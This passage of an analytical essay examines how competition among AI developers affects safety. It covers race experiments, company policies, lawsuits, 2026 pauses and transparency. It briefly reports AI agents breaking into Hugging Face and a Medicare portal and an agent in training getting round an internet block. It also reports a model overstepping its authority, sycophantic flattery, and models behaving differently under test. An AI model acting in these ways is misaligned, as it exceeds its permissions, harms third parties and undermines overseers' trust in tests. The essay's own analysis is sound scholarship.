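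*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a similar game. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company that raced against one other. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

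A player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of losing everything was the share of rounds the player had spent on unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 27 each. But a player who was always safe against an always unsafe rival would earn about 5.

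The data did not support the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe work were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so.

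The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafely, perhaps because unsafe play had put them ahead.

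The experiment also can't show how much racing increases unsafe play, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe work earned more in each round, so some participants might have chosen it even without a rival. Setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when others would suffer.

### Races between scientists

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides better evidence that competition itself lowers quality. Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, where the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The teams deposit their structures in the public Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore separate the quality of the work from the importance of the protein.

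They used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often others would cite its structure. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations (high potential) with those at the 10th (low potential). About 6% of low-potential structures were in a race between teams, and the share was about 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Scientists completed the high-potential structures about two and a half months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

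The gap in quality shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the structures, so it probably doesn't arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. Quality also fell less steeply with potential in structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first, as one would expect if competition was responsible. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

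Suspecting a rival seems to be enough to make scientists hurry. Only a little over 10% of even the most promising structures were in a recorded race, but teams in this field work in secret and cannot tell whether anyone is close.

Later teams made up for most of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. This is strong evidence that people under competitive pressure do worse work, including when others have to pay to fix it. The comparison with AI is limited, because a blurry protein structure is not a safety failure and AI companies face different pressures from university laboratories.

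### The argument over racing to AGI

In these models and studies, racers lower safety by choosing to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a further reason to worry that would apply even if a developer kept spending the same share of its budget on safety. The paper defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI agents that are at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work.

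The case for racing, as they reconstruct it, is that AGI is feasible soon and would let whoever controlled it first dominate everyone else. An authoritarian state that got there first could entrench its rule for good. Other countries are racing or soon will be, so holding back would only let them win. Supporters also want AGI early because it could cure diseases and raise growth. They argue that safety researchers need advanced systems both to study and to help with the work, so slower AI progress would also slow safety research. And if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become decisive.

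Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with a simple game. Two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Their main reply on safety research is that racing leaves less time to study each generation of AI systems. Suppose that racing makes AI development twice as fast. Safety researchers then have half as long to work with AI at any given level of capability, so they will have learned less by the time the next and more dangerous level arrives. This answers the claim that safety research needs advanced systems, because slower development provides the same systems and more time with each.

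Halving the time available for safety research would not necessarily halve its progress, since more researchers or AI assistants could make up some of the difference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect fierce competition to draw people and AI labour away from safety and into making systems more capable. They add that much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and a warning is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

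For these and other reasons, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. But 1 is more than 0, so with these numbers each country should still race. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they include both preventive war and loss of control among the risks of a race.

Their case therefore depends on two other claims. One is that the winner may not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. The other is that a country can influence whether its rival races, for instance by offering to cooperate. They remain unsure what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race.

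### Who bears the harm

The race models fit catastrophic risk better than they fit most present harms. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts all competing firms equally. Under that assumption, racing is a collective-action failure, in which each firm pursues its own interest and all end up worse off than if they had held back together.

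Competitors in this position have a selfish reason to make an agreement. Bova and colleagues consider a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms with enmity 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, they have less to lose if a rival wins, and their effective enmity falls to 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. A laggard gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

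Most present harms fall on people outside the competition. The hospital algorithm, for example, harmed Black patients rather than its developer. Such harms are externalities, meaning they fall on people other than those whose decisions cause them, so even a monopolist would spend too little on preventing them.

In a hypothetical example, a test costs a company $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm to other people. If the company is in a race, the delay would also lose it $3 million in sales to a rival, bringing the test's total cost to $4 million. Whether the company runs the test depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

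| Harm the company would pay for | Company without rivals | Company in a race |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Skips the test | Skips the test |
| $2 million | Runs the test | Skips the test |
| $5 million | Runs the test | Runs the test |

Racing changes whether the company runs the test only in the middle row. If the company pays for very little of the harm, it skips the test even without rivals, so ending the race would not help the victims. If it pays for all of the harm, it runs the test despite the race. Racing can therefore worsen an externality, but how much depends on how accountable the company is.

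Catastrophic risk involves an externality too. The people who run an AI company might die in a catastrophe along with billions of others, so a company that weighed only its own losses would accept more danger than the public would, even without a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar effect among racing states. If the loser's work can also cause the disaster, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and becomes less careful.

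On the mechanism test, racing at first contributes to present and catastrophic harms in the same way, because developers lose more ground to competitors when they spend time on precautions. But competitors who fear a catastrophe also have a reason to restrain each other, since they would be among its victims. They lack that reason when the victims are loan applicants or hospital patients, and they might even prefer an agreement to do less testing.

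Competition can also make companies safer if customers can recognise a dangerous product and switch to a better one. For example, a company whose chatbot insults users may lose them to a rival. The long races in Han and colleagues' model work a little like this, since a company caught acting unsafely loses income. But this pressure is missing when the people harmed can't switch. When a bank buys software to assess loans, software companies compete to satisfy the bank, not the applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. Families whom a tax authority falsely accuses of fraud can't move to another tax authority. Customers killed in a catastrophe couldn't switch either.

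## What the record shows about racing among AI companies

AI companies rarely explain publicly why they released a product when they did, so the evidence that competition influenced a decision varies in strength. A link to competition is admitted if the company states it, alleged if an opponent in court or an unnamed insider does, and inferred if an outsider concludes it from circumstances such as timing. An admission is usually the best evidence, although a company that blames its rivals may be making an excuse.

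### Chatbots and their launch dates

Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, one day after Google announced its own. At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. Within about a week, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited each conversation to five questions.

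Nadella admitted that Microsoft was racing, but he didn't admit that it had tested less as a result. Brauner and Chan inferred that it had when they wrote that Microsoft had "rushed the release". The inference is reasonable because ordinary users found the fault within days, and a few weeks of long test conversations would probably have exposed it too.

The evidence of racing is weaker for OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The version released on 25 April 2025 was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked it.

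Any link to competition here is inferred. A company that competes for users has a reason to please them, but so does a monopolist that wants people to spend more time with its product. Testers noticed something wrong before the release, so lack of time was not obviously the problem, and more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to follow up their doubts.

The most serious allegation concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. In their *Complaint*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. They say OpenAI brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present new versions of its Gemini model, and squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. Their lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about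 whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy that ChatGPT had not caused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which still listed the case among the lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a newer suit that has joined a coordinated group of claims over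 the model's behaviour.

Racing contributed to Adam's death only if OpenAI moved the launch because of Google, the move shortened the tests, longer tests would have led OpenAI to fix the fault, and the fault contributed to his death. The third condition looks doubtful even if a jury accepts the family's account of the launch, because OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to find the fault in a product that millions of people were using.

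The Raines' other allegations suggest a different cause for what happened in those months. According to Fortune, they claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety. A company without rivals would face less pressure to keep users from leaving, but it could make the same choice because longer sessions might still earn it more money.

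### Less time for tests

In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported earlier that month that testers sometimes had only days with a new model, when they once had months. People familiar with the process, whom the newspaper did not name, alleged that competitive pressure was the cause.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a different reason for changing the company's tests. The framework is OpenAI's policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that new techniques for training models to reason allowed it to release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". It said it would check those tests from time to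 time with slower, more thorough ones.

Both explanations could be true. Better techniques made frequent releases possible but not necessary, and competition is an obvious reason for OpenAI to release each improvement quickly. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, since a computer can run tests in an afternoon that would take people weeks. To show that the change was dangerous, someone would need to find faults that the older tests would have caught and the newer ones missed.

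Haste of this kind could reduce testing for present harms, such as a chatbot flattering vulnerable people, or for catastrophic ones, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. The effect on each kind of harm depends on which tests the company drops and whether it would have acted on the results.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The *Preparedness Framework* also contains a clause about competitors. Suppose another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", provided that it

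- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did,
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to show this.

OpenAI gives the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The argument for such a clause is sensible. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards will prevent fewer attacks while still inconveniencing scientists with legitimate questions. But Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Its conditions are also weaker than they appear if several companies adopt it.

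Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. Two careful companies are at 8, and a careless one releases a model at 3. Each careful company can drop to 4 and still be more protective than the careless one. Each can also argue that lowering its safeguards adds little risk, because a less protected model is already available. If both do this, the least careful company has set the level for all three. Even if it later withdraws its model, the other two will still be at 4 instead of 8 unless they raise their safeguards again.

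In this clause OpenAI admits that it could lower its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, but this is not evidence that it has done so. The clause also covers only the severe harms in the framework, not problems such as flattery or bad medical advice.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its previous policy included a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

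Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, in remarks repeated by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement relayed by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

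The company still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly powerful model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their protection |

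The first promise resembles the behaviour of the leader in the race models, which can be more careful when its lead is large. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in those models. Anthropic also concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

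This is the clearest admission in the record that competition weakened a safety commitment. But Anthropic was preparing for a problem it expected, being overtaken by less careful developers, and writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The new policy also requires regular public risk reports, with external review for some of them, which the company presents as a gain in accountability. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders still thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth much.

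The admission may also flatter Anthropic a little, because fear of being overtaken by competitors is a more attractive reason for dropping a promise than the expense of keeping it. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two reasons apart. Even a company without competitors would have faced the expense.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two AI companies stopped work on their best models, which would be surprising if racing were as powerful as these policies suggest.

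| When | What slowed down | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks | Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| September | OpenAI paused training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | An agent in training had got round a block on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority |
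| November | Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks | No safety incident, according to its chief executive |

Press reports at the time gave the details of OpenAI's decisions, and on 18 November the company confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pausing training or holding back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It wrote that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The requirements also cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

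Employees and leaders of AI companies also called for everyone to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a similar aim. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

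On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next. The same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, eleven weeks of such appeals had produced a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws.

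These events could mean that the pressure to race is weak, or that it is strong but eases after something goes wrong. If it were weak, companies would slow down before an accident without waiting for their rivals to do the same, and they would see little need for a law binding those rivals.

OpenAI fits the second description better. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, and its broader pause in September came after another escape. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against a simple racing account, because OpenAI stopped that model over an internal test result before the public could use it. But OpenAI had tightened its requirements after July, so it is hard to know whether the same result would have stopped a release in June.

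OpenAI also continued to release powerful models, and in early September it began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had just classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards, so the release doesn't prove recklessness, but a company that no longer felt any competitive pressure might have waited longer.

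Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident. Amodei wrote that it "was not caused by any safety incidents", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to meet a higher safety standard than it could then achieve. It moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to making them safer, began to transfer more than 100 other employees, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to.

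The delay was still limited, because smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. OpenAI had already slowed down, so Anthropic had less to lose by doing the same, and Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year. A single six-week delay under these conditions is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

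The appeals for a slowdown are better evidence for racing than against it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is an admission from insiders, though it describes general pressure rather than a particular decision. Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else would ensure that every company complies. A company leader who did not see competitors as a threat would have less reason to ask for one.

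A less flattering reading is that slowing down suits these companies financially. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与"上限"限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the article on Amodei's essay, cites the journalist Reed Albergotti, who points out that each new model costs far more than the last. If companies stop spending billions on racing each other, investors can more easily see how they will make a profit. Anthropic had been publicly traded for eleven days when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose 16% that day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown, but fewer new models would mean fewer orders for his company.

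The technology adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because small companies cannot afford the fixed costs of compliance that large ones can. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies, in the same UA.News article, that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this argument is happening in public, before voters who distrust AI. Tabarrok's point is a good one. Even if Sacks is right, his charge doesn't refute the companies' account of the race, because a company can want protection from smaller rivals and also fear what larger ones will do.

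The companies also have a legal reason for not agreeing to stop. UA.News reports that an agreement between competitors to slow down could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. In August, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all the drivers must slow down and nobody may overtake, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement, and they still had none at the beginning of December.

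The proposals mostly concern biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, as one would expect if competitors restrain each other mainly when they would share the damage. A rule about how soon a company may use one model to build the next would probably have made no difference to Adam Raine.

### Whether the race is real

The companies' own statements make it hard to deny that they compete, but some researchers doubt the larger claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence and that neither can risk stopping. They argue that the race is partly a story that companies and governments tell to avoid regulation, and that people worried about AI risk helped to start it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could itself encourage people to neglect safety and could make conflict more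 likely. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had written a paper calling the race *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give examples of how the idea that the United States is racing China to build advanced AI has spread in American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to victory. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Yet Rendall and colleagues think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, Americans who refuse to slow down because of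 China may be competing mostly with each other.

The charge that people who worry about AI risk have encouraged racing also has some basis. Rendall and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the original race model, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among the writers who argued that the first to reach superintelligence might take over the world. Their arguments were warnings, but a government that believes the winner will rule the world has a strong reason to try to win. Anthropic's argument that careful developers must keep up with careless ones has a similar effect, because each company that accepts it becomes another competitor for the rest.

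However, believing they are in a race can change what people do even if there is no prize. The United States built far more missiles than the Soviet Union because it wrongly believed it was behind, and biologists rush their work when they merely suspect that a rival is close. Under the race model's formula, with enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. If it wrongly believes it is only 0.1 ahead, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster.

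This reply answers the objection only if the people who talk about a race believe in it. If an executive mentions China only to avoid a rule she would have opposed anyway, she would act the same way without the race. Racing would then fail the removal test, and the cause would be her wish to escape oversight. If she believes in the race but is wrong, reliable information about what China is doing might make her more careful, and might be much easier to arrange than a treaty.

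A company that sincerely fears being overtaken should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, while one that uses the race as an excuse should find another reason to object. By this standard the appeals of November 2026 look sincere, but the companies have given up little so far. OpenAI's leaders did not specify what role government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei was more specific, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress. But UA.News reported that in October, after the text of a bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, one of the company's chief lobbyists had to promise changes on that point.

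## Secrecy and models nobody can explain

OpenAI could settle part of the dispute over GPT-4o's launch by publishing its testing records, and keeping them private is a form of institutional secrecy. But the records would not fully explain why the model gave a user a particular answer. That is because of model opacity, which means that nobody can yet trace a chatbot's reply through billions of numerical settings to reasons a person would recognise.

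### Three forms of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the information scholar Jenna Burrell described three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions:

- A company or government keeps the algorithm secret, for instance to protect it from competitors or to stop people from gaming it.
- Most people cannot read code.
- Machine learning works on a scale and in a way that even experts with the code in front of them cannot follow.

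Publishing a large machine-learning system's code would end the secrecy, and education or expert help would overcome the difficulty of reading it, but neither would be enough to explain the system. One of Burrell's examples was a spam filter that gives each word a weight. An expert can read every weight, but the weights don't resemble a person's reason for recognising a scam, such as an implausible story about a fortune abroad.

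Code is hard to read, so a family accused of fraud on the basis of an algorithm's output may still need an expert to interpret the records, even if it receives all of them. Publication therefore mostly helps people who can find an expert.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, makes a similar distinction. It defines institutional transparency as how much information organisations publicly disclose, such as their training data, safety measures and decision-making processes. Algorithmic transparency is how much people can know about the factors behind a system's output, including its inner workings, its training data and what it would have decided in other circumstances.

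These two definitions overlap, but a company that discloses its training data may still be unable to explain its model. The review's term "interpretability", the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, is closer to the opposite of model opacity.

Developers can choose to end their secrecy, but doing so would not enable them to understand their models. According to Bengio and colleagues, even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways. Some capabilities are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Several companies already publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download and inspect all of these weights, yet nobody can fully explain what the models do.

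Nobody chose to make large models opaque, but companies still influence how much harm the opacity does, partly by choosing where to use them. A bank could assess loan applications with a short list of published rules instead of a neural network. A developer could spend more on interpretability research, or hold back a model it doesn't understand well enough. These options all take time or money, so racing may discourage them.

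### How secrecy leads to harm

People who suffer a present harm may never discover that an AI system contributed to it. If they do, they may be unable to prove it, because the company has the evidence. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 80 of every 1,000 creditworthy women and 40 of every 1,000 creditworthy men. Each rejected woman sees only her own case, which could be bad luck. Someone would have to compare the bank's decisions about thousands of applicants to see that creditworthy women are twice as likely as creditworthy men to be rejected.

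A comparison like this exposed the bias in the hospital algorithm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They could find this without a breakthrough in interpretability because they had access to data that patients did not have.

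Secrecy contributes to catastrophic risk mainly by hiding what unreleased models can do. A developer might find that its new model can help someone build a biological weapon, or that the model evaded monitoring during a test. If the developer tells nobody, the government cannot prepare defences or demand better security, and rival developers may not look for the same problem in their own models. The danger remains even if the developer never releases the model, because someone could steal it or it could escape from a test.

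Secrecy between countries adds a different danger, which is that two rivals could each believe they would win a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Publishing more would help only partly, because a government that can't reliably assess its own AI can't tell its rival much about it.

On the mechanism test, secrecy leads to both kinds of harm because people who could act lack the information they need, though that information differs for each harm. After a bank rejects an applicant, she needs records about herself and people like her. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe needs a model's test results before the developer releases the model or even uses it internally. Neither a law giving applicants access to their records nor a confidential report on a dangerous model would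 meet both needs.

Model opacity also affects the two kinds of harm differently. Researchers can often measure discrimination by counting a model's decisions, even if they can't explain any of them. This can be enough to prove that the software is unfair, though it doesn't tell an applicant why the bank rejected her.

Counting failures in tests works badly for rare and disastrous behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing it. Over ten million tasks in real use, the model would do it about 100 times. A good explanation of the model's inner workings might expose the fault before the behaviour occurs.

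Tests may also mislead because models behave differently when being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A developer could then publish all its test results honestly and still give regulators false confidence. This is the clearest case in which full disclosure would leave much of the danger in place.

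### Two late disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not report this to the Australian government until September. One of Google's models entered three companies' systems during a test in May, and Google confirmed this only after a press report.

A late report can result from failed monitoring rather than secrecy, as when a developer takes three months to notice an intrusion. If the developer knew from the start, the delay was a choice. A developer may have good reasons to wait before telling the public, such as finding out what happened or keeping other attackers from exploiting the same weakness. But those reasons do not justify keeping the information from the organisation whose system the agent entered, because that organisation has to know about the weakness before it can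 fix it.

The Medicare incident is relevant to both present harm and catastrophic risk. If an agent sees patients' files, those patients may lose privacy and have an interest in knowing. The incident may also have been a near miss for loss of control, because an agent went where it had no permission to go. One prompt report could have addressed both concerns, which is unusual for information that companies withhold.

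Google's test came before the Medicare incident and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An early public account of the test might have prompted other developers to check their own systems. It would have prevented the later incidents only if they had similar causes and the developers had acted on the warning, so nobody can say how much difference it would have made.

Late disclosure also makes public counts of AI incidents less reliable. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The increase could mean that AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or more people are reporting problems. An outside database can't include an incident that only the developer knows about. A researcher who used the database's 2026 figures in August would have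 missed the Medicare incident, which had happened two months earlier.

### What companies disclose

The best overall measure of institutional secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 items of information about their flagship models, with one point for each item a company adequately discloses. The index has 34 items on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release.

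Seven companies filled in a report on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could object to their scores and supply further information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

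The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about these subjects:

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as its size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, including its energy and water use | 26% |
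| The model's users, products and benefits | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks and tests for them | 32% |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall may not mean that companies became less transparent, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues added 55 new items and changed the other 36, often to make them stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which reported the 2025 results that October, rightly advises caution about the fall.

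The set of companies scored also changed. Midjourney and xAI were new to the Index in 2025, and their low scores account for almost five points of the fall. Without them, the average would have been about 45.5. The number of companies that prepared reports also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 had come from new information that companies published in their reports.

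Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its flagship model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them. This is better evidence of a decline in transparency than the change in the average.

The total score is also a poor measure of danger, because every item counts equally. A company gets as much credit for publishing a list of changes to its model as for publishing the results of its risk tests. All 13 companies published a list of changes, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk test results when they released their models. Only three of the 13 published evidence of how well their protective measures worked.

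The Index includes policies for reporting incidents, but a policy does not guarantee prompt reports. OpenAI earned five of the seven points for monitoring after release, compared with Google's three, yet took until September to report the Medicare incident. The Index covers only released models, so it cannot measure secrecy about the unreleased models that may matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Whether racing causes secrecy

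Racing gives a company a reason to keep secrets, because publishing how it built a model could help rivals build a better one. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Index, used OpenAI as an example of how the industry was becoming less transparent.

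Disclosure about computing power fits this explanation. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that probably used the most, and suggest that companies may see their computing resources as an important competitive advantage.

Legal risk may also explain secrecy about training data. Writers and artists are suing several developers over the use of their work, and a detailed account of the data could strengthen their cases. Anthropic has settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Companies might likewise avoid publishing risk tests because people harmed by a model could use the results in court. A company with no competitors would have these legal reasons for secrecy too. If racing ended, companies might therefore reveal more about computing power but still keep secret their training data and the risk tests their models failed.

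Competition can also encourage disclosure when customers want the information. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, since good results help sell a product. The three most transparent companies all sold mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, although Wan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

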